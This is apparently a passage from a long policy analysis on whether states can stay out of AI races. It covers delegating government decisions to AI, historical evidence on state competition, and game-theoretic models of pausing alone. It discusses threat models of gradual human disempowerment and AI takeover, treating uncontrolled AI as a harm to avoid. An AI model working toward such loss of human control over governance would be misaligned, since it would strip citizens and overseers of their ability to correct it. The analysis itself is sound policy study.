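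The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from the 82,567 observations in the main regression. Every country has the same concentration figure in a given year, so the evidence on concentration comes from fewer than 200 distinct years, and neighbouring years are much alike. In a separate test with one observation per year, concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the pace of adoption. Its estimated effect shrinks by about a third when the test controls for the worldwide spread of democracy. Other slow changes over the two centuries could explain part of the remaining effect.

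This evidence does not directly concern either AI race. It is closer to the delegation race, which is about using existing technology, because Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the rate at which people invented the twenty technologies. Their result supports the claim that rivalry helps governments override domestic resistance. The main reason for caution is that telephones and tractors do not replace ministers. If states began to automate government itself, the people resisting would include officials and the citizens who rely on those officials.

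### How rarely states now die

Selection would be strongest if states that fell behind ceased to exist, as they often used to. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Since 1945 only a few have, such as South Vietnam, which North Vietnam took over in 1975. Fazal attributes this decline mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States enforced because it saw stable borders as a key to stability. Nuclear weapons also helped, as did trade, since a country that can buy its neighbour's resources has less reason to seize them.

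Even before 1945, conquest was a poor way of selecting efficient governments, since states often died because of their location and many later came back. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that the link between a state's power and its survival was weak, and that the states most at risk were buffers, which lie between two rivals. Poland vanished from the map in 1795 largely because it lay between Austria, Prussia and Russia. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and they were more likely to do so if their people resisted.

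States also keep many policies that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and burning fossil fuels makes workers ill. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he added bans on genetic engineering and the decision to have few children. No rival has conquered a country because of any of these. States may therefore also be able to have officials read what they sign, even if this puts them at a disadvantage.

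This objection is serious, but it does not defeat the theory. Selection can work even if states survive, because losing influence or fearing defeat may be enough to make a government copy a rival. Competition also affects some parts of government much more than others. Since at least 1850, non-Western countries have generally adopted new weapons much faster than other new technology, according to *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*. We might therefore expect armies to copy a rival's automation within years, and courts and pension offices to copy it slowly or not at all.

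The protection may also weaken. In *State Death*, Fazal warned that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), three years after Russia invaded Ukraine, she described the norm as crumbling. If she is right, the past eighty years are an unreliable guide to what will happen to a state that falls behind.

Secure borders do not put citizens in charge of their government, and a ruler who faces no foreign threat may need their support less. Fazal notes that Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders.

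### A future that nobody chose

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition develops the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Only the choices of those who held power before the process began count, because their successors may well come to like the result. The definition excludes competition set up on purpose, such as an election or a market, and compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied. A future can meet the definition whether it is good or bad.

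Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming themselves, or die. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody was in a position to choose it for humanity. He admits in the interview that no memoirs survive from the period. We can infer from bones that early farmers were less healthy, but we can only guess that they would have preferred the older life.

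Assadi thinks that modern freedom from such pressure may be temporary, for two reasons. People in most countries now live far above subsistence because their economies have grown faster than their populations, but growth may one day reach a limit. Technology has also changed too quickly for competition to select the institutions that suit it best, and there would be time for that if progress slowed. Both arguments concern the very long run and are little help in judging whether a government could keep its officials for the next thirty years.

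He identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

- A world government could forbid practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Strong coordination could let separate actors enforce such limits on themselves. Fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, did this in the 1970s by drawing lots for fishing spots and moving one spot along each day. States have a harder task, because they hide information from each other and can break their promises.
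- A strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors.

None of these conditions guarantees that citizens stay in charge. A world government could be a tyranny, and Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global tyranny might outlast any before it, because nobody could compare it with life elsewhere. Assadi also suggests that people might choose the future by giving advanced AI fixed goals and letting it make the important decisions indefinitely. This would meet his definition of a chosen future, but it would still be a loss of human control over governance, since later generations could not reverse the decision.

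If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least the product of three numbers:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If the three probabilities were, for illustration, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their product would be 0.336, so an evolutionary future would have a probability of at least about 34 per cent. The figure is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. If there were also a 10 per cent chance that humanity died out or lost power to uncontrolled AI first, the minimum would fall to about 30 per cent. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. He argues that only someone very confident about at least one condition can dismiss the danger. The product falls below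 1 per cent, for instance, if any one of the three probabilities is below 0.01, or if all three are 0.2.

The weak point is the assumption that competitive pressure inevitably decides the outcome. Assadi's example of nuclear power suggests that states without any of the three protections can resist this pressure for decades. If there is only an even chance that the pressure would be strong enough to decide the outcome, the figure of 34 per cent falls to 17. That is still large, but it now depends on a fourth guess, about the strength of competitive pressure, which Milner and Solstad, and Fazal, were trying to learn from history.

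### Holding out behind a defensive advantage

Defensive advantage is the only one of Assadi's conditions that a state could use without anyone else's agreement, so a state that stops alone would naturally rely on it to hold out. In the illustrative game, defensive advantage reduces l, the loss from being the only state that keeps people in charge.

Assadi's example is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for most of history farmers could not cross the sea in force. The water protected the islanders, so they did not have to fight well or reach any agreement with the farmers. Distance may not be the whole explanation, since people who grew crops had settled the nearby Nicobar Islands long before Europeans came. The Andamanese also had a reputation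 for attacking sailors who landed.

Better ships ended this protection. The British founded a lasting penal settlement on the islands in 1858, and disease and violence reduced the largest group of islanders from several thousand people to a few dozen. The Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island, still refuse all contact. Their arrows deter a lone visitor, but their safety, which once came from a defensive advantage, now depends on the goodwill of the much stronger Indian state, which forbids anyone to land. The Sentinelese may not be able to tell the difference.

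The Andamanese also never gave anything up, as far as we know. People usually cite Japan as the state that had a powerful technology and turned away from it. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, during the civil wars, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family unified the country around 1600, its government restricted gunmaking and then most foreign contact. The American writer Noel Perrin made the story famous in a 1979 book. In his telling, the samurai went back to the sword partly because they disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained warrior from a distance. On this account, Japan left an arms race and stayed out of it for more than two centuries.

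Historians have since doubted much of this. The Tokugawa regulated guns but did not abolish them, and lords kept them in their armouries. The historian David Howell has described how common guns were in villages, where farmers used them to scare animals away from crops. Japanese gunmaking stagnated mainly because the wars had stopped, which left the government little reason to buy better guns even without a decision to renounce them.

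The corrected version is still useful because it shows two kinds of protection. Within Japan, a single government kept rival lords from arming against each other, which is Assadi's first condition on a small scale. The sea and the limited interest of European powers kept foreign competitors away. Only this second protection resembles the situation of a state that stops competing while others continue, and it failed when American steam warships arrived in 1853. Japan signed treaties on terms it disliked, its lords bought modern rifles, and the Tokugawa government fell in 1868.

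What followed fits Dafoe's theory fairly well. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) contrasts the Meiji government, which modernised the Japanese state, with Qing China, which failed to modernise. *State Building in China and Japan After 1850* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2017) argues that the same foreign threat pushes a small state towards centralising and modernising but puts conflicting pressures on a large one. Japan survived by copying its competitors, which meant giving up the way of life that isolation had protected. China copied them less successfully and gradually disintegrated.

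In both cases outsiders developed the technology that ended the isolation, and the people who depended on that isolation could not stop them. A state that keeps people in charge would face the same danger, but it need not be as ignorant as Tokugawa Japan. It could keep studying AI, use it for advice, and build defences against whatever its rivals were deploying. It would also have less natural protection, because oceans don't stop cyberattacks.

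Assadi mentions a more patient strategy, in which a group competes hard until it is safe and only then begins to live by its own values. A state could delegate now, build defences no rival could overcome, and bring its officials back afterwards. But Assadi points out that competition can change what the competitors want. By the time such a state was safe, the people and systems running it might no longer have the goal of bringing the officials back.

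### Whether nuclear weapons would be enough

Nuclear weapons are the closest modern equivalent to the sea as a protection against invasion. North Korea's economic output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but as Assadi notes, its nuclear weapons and the artillery it can aim at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. A nuclear-armed state that kept people in charge might fall far behind economically and still be too dangerous to invade.

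Nuclear deterrence also suits human decision-makers better than air defence does. If enough weapons would survive an attack, the government does not have to respond within minutes, and a slow decision to retaliate deters almost as well as a quick one. A state could therefore keep its officers in command of its most important weapons without losing much.

Nuclear weapons, however, deter attacks on a state's existence much better than they deter smaller attacks. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons. A rival with automated forces might take one island or one shipping lane at a time, and each loss would be too small to justify a nuclear reply. The state would then need conventional forces that could keep up with the rival's, and the pressure to delegate would return.

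Nuclear weapons also do not protect a state from falling behind. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of them, and no enemy invaded it. But its leaders began radical reforms in the 1980s, partly because its economy was falling behind its competitors', and by the end of 1991 it no longer existed. A government that kept humans in charge could likewise be safe from invasion and still lose the support of citizens who saw people abroad living better.

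The nuclear weapons must also keep working. AI might become able to find submarines and mobile launchers, though this danger is disputed, and Assadi raises the possibility that blocking missiles could suddenly become easy. If only one nuclear power could block them, it might be able to conquer the rest. So the race to build better AI could remove the protection of a state that had left the race to delegate.

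For a nuclear power, deterrence would probably remove most of the danger of conquest for as long as its weapons could survive an attack, which lowers l considerably. But only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others would have to rely on an ally, and an ally that had delegated its own military decisions might expect its partners to react at the same speed. Deterrence also gives a government no reason to want its citizens in charge.

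### When a state no longer needs its citizens

A state that can safely restore human control must also want to, and delegation may weaken the people who would demand it. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers needed money and men for their wars and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Parliaments and civil rights grew partly out of these bargains. If he was right, military competition once helped citizens gain influence over their governments, and AI could reverse the effect by letting a state compete without its citizens' help.

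Kulveit and colleagues give taxes as an example of how this could happen. For over a century, about 60 per cent of national income in the United States has gone to workers. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taxes on people's work provide 80 per cent of a government's revenue. If half of the workers go on strike, the government loses 40 per cent of its revenue and has to negotiate. If those taxes provide only 10 per cent, the same strike costs the government 5 per cent, and it can wait for the strike to end.

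Soldiers and officials have similar leverage, because a ruler cannot govern if enough of them refuse. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016) of William McNeill's book *The Pursuit of Power* summarises the broader point that changes in the cost and scarcity of weapons change how concentrated power is within a society. It is unclear whether AI would concentrate power or spread it. Expensive systems that only a state can run would favour rulers, whereas cheap drones might be as useful to rebels as to an army.

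States that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison, and they do not all support the pessimistic view. Norway was a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Courts, elections and constitutions can evidently outlast the conditions that produced them, and Assadi counts some long-lived constitutions among the clearest evidence that past choices can shape later history. Retired people also keep their votes, although they no longer work and nobody would conscript them, and democratic governments are afraid to ignore them.

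This reply shows that citizens can lose one kind of leverage and still control the state, but it is less convincing if they lose every kind at once. Norway taxes oil, but it still needs Norwegians to do its office work, police its streets and serve in its army. A court can order a minister to stop because police officers and civil servants will act on the ruling. If machines under the minister's command did their work, whether the ruling took effect would depend on how somebody had set up those machines. Kulveit and colleagues remark that it is hard to recognise how much relying on human work matters because we have never seen what happens without it. For the same reason, there is no example of a state that lost all such dependence to show whether it would become a tyranny or stay free.

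While citizens still pay the taxes and staff the offices, they can demand laws that would protect them later, such as a right to have a person decide an appeal. They will have less bargaining power to obtain such laws once they no longer staff the offices.

### When officials forget how to decide

A government that wants its human officials back might find that it no longer has any who can do the work. Suppose a ministry has 1,000 people who can judge a difficult case without AI, and it stops training new ones. If 8 per cent leave each year, 434 remain after ten years and 189 after twenty. These numbers are invented, and they are optimistic in one respect, because people who stay but never decide a case will also get worse at it.

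*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that such a decline can reinforce itself. When institutions bypass human deliberation because they see it as an expensive bottleneck, their staff lose the expertise to question AI, which makes human judgment look even less worth paying for. Once expertise falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution under pressure will spend. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach this point after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if they have procedures for contesting decisions. The mechanism is plausible without these estimates, which deserve little weight because they come from a single author's equations and assumptions, not from observations of real institutions.

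To include this obstacle in the illustrative game, let r be what a state loses by rebuilding its human offices, including through the mistakes officials make while they relearn their work. If both states have delegated, one gains by stopping alone only if k, the harm from losing control, is larger than l + r. With k = 5 and l = 4, returning is still worthwhile if r is 0.5 but not if r is 2. If r rises above 5, even two states that trust each other completely would do worse by going back together than by staying as they are.

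A society that expects to last should give r less weight, because it would rebuild once and keep the restored control for generations. A government that faces an election in two years might give r more weight, because it would bear the expense and the early mistakes while its successors got most of the benefit.

An institution can recover a lost skill if somebody still has it. In 2015 the US Naval Academy began to teach navigation by the stars again, years after dropping it, because the navy worried that an enemy might disable its satellites. In this case rivalry between states favoured a human skill, as a backup in case the machines failed. A ministry could keep a similar backup by having some officials decide a sample of real cases without AI every year. Sahoo likewise proposes reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, arguing that people lose the ability if they never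 use it. Either measure would cost money and slow some decisions down, so the offices under the most competitive pressure are the least likely to adopt it.

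## What happens when one state stops alone

A government that still has capable officials must also believe that it can keep them in charge without losing too much to rivals that keep racing. Most people who have written about stopping alone think a state would lose too much, but nearly all of them are discussing the development race. Their arguments apply only partly to a state that wants to stay out of the delegation race.

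### The case against stopping alone

Opponents of stopping alone argue that a state that does so gives its rival an advantage, and that it gains little safety because the rival keeps building the dangerous technology.

According to LawAI, American advocates of racing argued after DeepSeek's success that the country could win only by racing and that losing would be a disaster. *Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion on its own path to superintelligence.

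Even people who want to slow AI down accept much of this. Amodei told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. In September 2026 he nevertheless called for slower progress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps, but his company committed to taking only one of them alone, letting outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. The other two, common limits among companies in democracies and then an agreement with authoritarian governments, need others' consent. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that he wanted democracies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

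President Trump objected even to this, answering that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Anthropic itself has made the second claim, about safety. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes it as saying that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic also thinks a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. Anthropic was writing about companies, but the same reasoning applies to states.

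Together, the two claims can justify accepting a lot of danger. Rendall and colleagues expect that officials who find lagging behind a rival unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how bad losing control is compared with losing the race, and on how much one state's caution reduces the risk.

### A model in which stopping alone can pay

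Roussel and his co-authors built a model around this comparison. It describes a development race between two states, each of which chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Five quantities matter:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | How far the leader is ahead (the capability gap) | 0 or 0.2 |
| W | How much better it is to win than to lose safely, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
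| C | How bad uncontrolled superintelligence is, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | Varies |
| σ | Uncertainty, which lets the weaker state win sometimes | 0.1 |
| s | The chance that AI built by a racing state stays under control | 0.85 |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C in a disaster. If a pausing state wins, its AI is certain to be safe. If a racing state wins, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent.

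When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). This is 50 per cent if the states are equal and 88 per cent if the gap is 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^b, where b = (1 − s)/σ. Here b is 1.5, so its odds are multiplied by about 4.5. If one of two equal states pauses alone, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent.

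Let P be a state's chance of winning when both choose alike, R its chance when it races alone, and S its chance when it pauses alone. Suppose first that the rival pauses. By racing, the state adds R − P to its chance of winning, and each extra win is worth W. But every one of its wins now carries a risk of 1 − s that a prize worth 1 becomes a disaster costing C, a loss of 1 + C. It should therefore pause if

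R × (1 − s) × (1 + C) ≥ W × (R − P)

With two equal states, the left side is 0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + C) and the right side is 0.32. A state should therefore join a mutual pause once C reaches about 1.6, where losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

Now suppose that the rival races. By pausing, the state gives up P − S of its chance of winning. Each of those wins was worth only sW more than losing, because it might have ended in disaster. In return, the wins it still gets are safe. It should pause if

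S × (1 − s) × (1 + C) ≥ sW × (P − S)

The left side is now only 0.18 × 0.15 × (1 + C), because the state's caution helps only if it wins despite pausing. The right side is 0.27. A state should therefore stop alone only if C is at least 8.9.

Substituting the formulas for R and S gives two general thresholds:

- Pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−b)) − 1
- Pause if the rival races: C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (1 − P) × (e^b − 1) − 1

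These are the values of C at which each kind of state would pause, with W = 1 and s = 0.85:

| State | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a gap of 0.2, σ = 0.1 | Any value | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a gap of 0.2, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A leader is far more willing than a laggard to stop alone because it is still likely to win if it does. With a gap of 0.2, a state that pauses while its rival races wins 62 per cent of the time if it is the leader and 3 per cent of the time if it is the laggard. The laggard's caution therefore almost never makes any difference.

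Roussel and his co-authors divide the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both states to race. Two equal states with σ = 0.1 are in this world when C is below 1.6. Trust is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one in which both states race and one in which both pause. Equal states are in this world when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. With a gap of 0.2, this happens when C is between 1.4 and 3.6.

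If C is above 3.6, the laggard does better to pause if the leader pauses too. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, so a mutual pause is the only equilibrium, even though the laggard would not pause alone until C reached 16.4. A clear leader that fears losing control can therefore stop at a much lower C than two equal states could.

Where governments stand on this scale depends on what they believe. *The Selfish Moratorium* cites opinion polls, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that people now take the harm from losing control more seriously, but acknowledges that investment and political rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain from racing.

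### What the result depends on

In this model, the case for stopping alone depends entirely on the chance that a state that has stopped will still win. If that chance were zero instead of 18 per cent, a state that stopped would lose to its rival, and the risk of disaster would be 15 per cent whether it stopped or raced. Racing would give it a 42.5 per cent chance of a safe win, so it would race however large C was. This is the standard case against stopping alone, and the model does not refute it for a state that really closes its programme.

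The paper describes pausing as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but in its model a state that pauses keeps competing at a disadvantage. The thresholds therefore apply better to a state that builds very carefully than to one that stops building.

Roussel and his co-authors fix the risk of racing at 15 per cent, a figure they take from surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their model uses the same number, 1 − s, for the danger of racing and for the speed a state gains by it, so raising one raises the other. If the risk doubles to 30 per cent, the threshold for joining a mutual pause falls from 1.6 to 0.6, while the threshold for stopping alone rises from 8.9 to 21.3. If the risk doubles but the gain in speed stays the same, the threshold for stopping alone falls to 3.1. Whether greater danger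 should make a state more willing to stop alone thus depends on how much speed it can gain by being reckless, which nobody has measured.

Doubling σ, in contrast, makes pausing much more attractive, because a careful state's chance of winning rises from 18 to 32 per cent. The paper interprets σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in its equations one state always wins, and σ only determines how often a slower state wins by luck. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has a different reason not to race, which is that there may be nothing to win.

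Both states also choose only once, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Real governments can stop, watch and start again. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. In one equilibrium, the leading firm pauses while its rival keeps racing, then resumes when safety research or the rival catches up. It loses some of its lead but stays in the race. To do this, it must know how far its rival has progressed and be able to restart quickly.

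In the delegation race, most of the harm (k) falls on the state that delegates, so the thresholds do not apply, and a state is better off stopping alone whenever k exceeds l.

### Whether the laggard should stop first

If any state stops alone in Roussel's model, it will probably be the leader. *Pause from Behind*, an essay on the development race, argues that the laggard should stop instead, and prove to the leader that it has. The reason given is that a leader without a close pursuer can be more careful, and a laggard that cannot win might as well lose to a careful leader.

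The essay gives four conditions under which this is the laggard's best choice:

- It cannot catch up at present speeds.
- The leader will not slow down so much that the laggard could overtake it.
- The laggard would rather live under the leader than have AI take over.
- The first state to cross some threshold will control the world, so second place is worth nothing.

Stopping can make sense for the laggard even if the leader probably won't follow. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the leader would pause in response, and that its pause would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 10 percentage points. By stopping, the laggard reduces the expected risk by 2 points, and it gives up nothing because it had no chance of winning the race.

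The result changes if the laggard has even a small chance of winning. If that chance were 5 per cent, stopping would mean giving it up to reduce the risk of a takeover by those 2 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if a takeover is at least 2.5 times as bad as winning is good.

The leader will pause in response only if it can see whether the laggard starts again, is sure of staying ahead if both resume, and expects no breakthrough that would let the laggard overtake it.

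Roussel's laggard stops only once C reaches 16.4 because its choice has no effect on how carefully the leader builds. The leader's AI carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster whenever the leader races, even if the laggard has stopped. By stopping, the laggard gives up 7.2 percentage points of its chance of a safe win and reduces the chance of disaster by only 0.4 points. Suppose instead that the leader responds to the laggard's stopping by taking enough care to cut its own risk from 15 to 10 per cent. Stopping then reduces the chance of disaster by 5.3 points, and the laggard's threshold falls from 16.4 to about 1.4, making it as willing to stop as the leader was.

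So the disagreement is about whether the leader's caution depends on what the laggard does. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that it does, since the leader in its model takes more precautions as its lead grows. But a leader may have other reasons to hurry. American AI companies race one another as well as China, and they would keep racing one another if the Chinese government closed its laboratories. A leader may also suspect that the laggard is still working in secret. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is not very encouraging either, because volunteers who were behind were, if anything, slightly more inclined to take risks.

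The essay recognises that, under this strategy, a leader could make its rival's position more hopeless by racing harder, which would increase the danger if the rival refused to give up. The author largely abandoned the argument in May 2026, after coming to think that progress may be too abrupt for such a sequence of pauses and that a short pause would not be enough to make AI safe.

In a delegation race, the fourth condition usually fails because no threshold ends the contest, and the second-fastest army is still safer than the third-fastest. A laggard that keeps its officers in command may make its rival feel secure enough to do the same, but its own forces are slower every day it does so. In a race with a threshold, it would only give up a prize it could never have won.

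### How a leader can spend its lead

A leading state can use its lead to slow down and take more care, rather than either racing or stopping. Suppose a state is six months ahead of its rival, and human review slows its AI research by a fifth. Each month it makes 0.8 months of progress while its rival makes a full month's, so the lead shrinks by 0.2 months every month and the rival draws level after 30 months. If the review slowed the research by a tenth, the lead would last 60 months.

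This calculation assumes that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, so it slows down as it gets closer and has less to copy. Gan supposes that a follower six months behind needs twelve months, not six, to catch a leader that has halted completely. This requires about four fifths of the follower's initial progress to come from copying.

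On these assumptions, a leader that slows by a fifth is never overtaken, because it still moves at 80 per cent of its original pace, while the follower could manage only about 20 per cent of that pace by its own research. The gap shrinks to about three quarters of its original size and stays there. If the leader later had to halt completely, the follower would draw level in about ten months instead of twelve.

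*America First* makes a similar argument about the free models that companies in other countries release. If much of these models' ability comes from American models, then slowing the American companies would slow the others too. The piece describes this as speculative. Gan's figures come from a scenario rather than from measurements, and the share of progress due to copying would be 94 per cent if the lead were four months instead of six, and 58 per cent if it were eight.

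In Gan's scenario, a pause by the leader alone reduces the risk of catastrophe nearly as much as a joint pause. The chance that either country causes a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race at full speed, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months to work on safety, and 27 per cent if both pause for that long. This contradicts the claim that stopping alone brings little safety, but it depends on the strong assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes its programme. The winner might, for example, use its AI to protect the world from its rival's. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own programme, the chance of catastrophe is 79 per cent even if both pause for two years.

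The leader must also choose the right moment to slow down. Gan finds that a ceiling on monthly risk makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the risk to the world while the follower races. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when AI is most powerful, which lets a less careful follower catch up.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down more than its lead of a few months suggests, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American laboratory could then match the Chinese one's speed with under a third of its own computing power. It could devote much of the rest to safety and to protecting its secrets,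 since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model.

Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might lose little time overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. The proposal is to slow research while continuing to use AI widely, including in the armed forces if necessary, so it would slow the development race but could leave the delegation race as fast as before, or make it faster.

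A state that makes decisions faster than its rival can pause to check every order without using up its lead, whereas delays in research add up. If the leader's systems prepare an order in one minute and the rival's take ten, the leader can give an officer nine minutes to check each order and still act as soon as the rival. The officer loses those nine minutes only if the rival's systems get faster or the rival stops checking its own orders.

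### What regulation costs

How long a lead lasts depends on how much rules and reviews slow a country down, and some writers think governments overestimate the delay. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the belief that a country must give up regulation to win the development race. That belief is true only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules cause serious delay, and being first adds more to security than careless development takes away.

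Abiri's main evidence that leads do not last is a public ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites the same tenfold advantage as a reason to think America can adopt safety rules without falling behind.

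The two arguments partly conflict. If computing power doesn't produce a lasting lead, a country can't rely on it to stay ahead while being cautious. Parrack would reply that computing power matters more now that AI does much of the research, which it did not yet do when Abiri's figures were collected. But if leads are short, a cautious state that falls behind should also be able to catch up, so it loses less by being cautious.

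Abiri notes that China also regulates AI. Its rules delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by roughly six months, but once the paperwork was standardised, most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks. A fixed delay is also less damaging than a permanent slowdown. If a company can train its next model while regulators examine the last, a six-month review puts its products six months behind once, whereas a rule that slows research by a fifth puts them another 2.4 months behind every year.

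Much of Abiri's evidence comes from other industries. In Britain, financial products tested under a regulator's supervision were approved for sale 40 per cent faster than usual. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. These cases show that good regulation can be much faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation, which is the comparison that matters to a government worried about a race. Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm, citing American banking reforms that raised costs by more than 50 billion dollars a year.

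Some opponents of new rules also think that caution can be profitable. According to 观察者网, David Sacks, who used to run AI policy for Trump, said that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous, and that trading some performance for reliability is good business. This is plausible where customers notice the failures, but the argument does not apply to a risk that falls mostly on people who are not customers.

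Abiri's third objection is that a country that removes safeguards makes itself less secure, for instance by making it easier for small groups to produce biological weapons. If this is right, a state could adopt some rules alone without any sacrifice, because they would be worth having whatever its rival does. But the most dangerous AI may come from abroad, where domestic rules do not apply.

None of these figures measures how much a government gives up by keeping people in charge of its own decisions. A rule that an official must decide each tax appeal adds salaries and waiting time but takes nothing from the country's AI laboratories. The claim that regulation does little harm to security is probably truer of such rules than of limits on research, except in parts of the armed forces where a delay of minutes matters.

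### A middle power between two racing states

Most countries are neither the leader nor a close pursuer. Roussel and his co-authors leave them out of the model because two countries hold most of the computing power and talent. What happens when a middle power stops alone depends on which race it leaves.

A small state loses little by leaving the development race, and it barely reduces the danger, because one of the two larger states will almost certainly finish first anyway. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, and an 85 per cent chance that its AI would stay under control. By stopping, it gives up a 0.85 per cent chance of the prize. It should stop if its programme costs more than that chance is worth, unless the programme's other benefits make up the difference.

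The leader also will not relax if a middle power stops, because the leader is watching its closest pursuer. *Pause from Behind* says its argument could extend to many states if all those behind the leader stopped, but that this would probably be much harder to achieve.

In the delegation race, a middle power decides about its own government, so it can gain much more by staying out. The main question is whether faster forces would save it from being overrun. Suppose the harm from defeat, including the loss of self-government, is 40, and the harm from losing human control without being defeated is 3.5. These numbers, like the probabilities below, are invented.

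| Position | Chance of defeat with people in charge | Chance of defeat after delegating | Expected loss with people in charge | Expected loss after delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from both rivals | 10% | 8% | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Between the two rivals | 40% | 10% | 16.0 | 7.2 |

The distant state should keep people in charge, because delegation would protect it very little. The state between the rivals should delegate its defences, unless it can find protection that does not depend on speed, such as terrain, dispersed forces or an ally. But even this state would gain no military advantage from automating its courts. Fazal's finding that buffer states were the most likely to die suggests that location may matter more to a middle power's choice than its wealth or its skill in AI.

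A middle power that stops developing advanced AI will probably have to buy it from one of the larger states. If its officials use the imported systems only for advice, they can keep governing, with some difficulty, when the supplier changes or withdraws the systems. If they have delegated decisions to the systems, the country's people may lose control of their government to a foreign state as well as to machines. A country without its own AI industry therefore has more reason than the two leading states to keep its officials practised in making decisions themselves.

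## Whether one state's restraint leads rivals to follow

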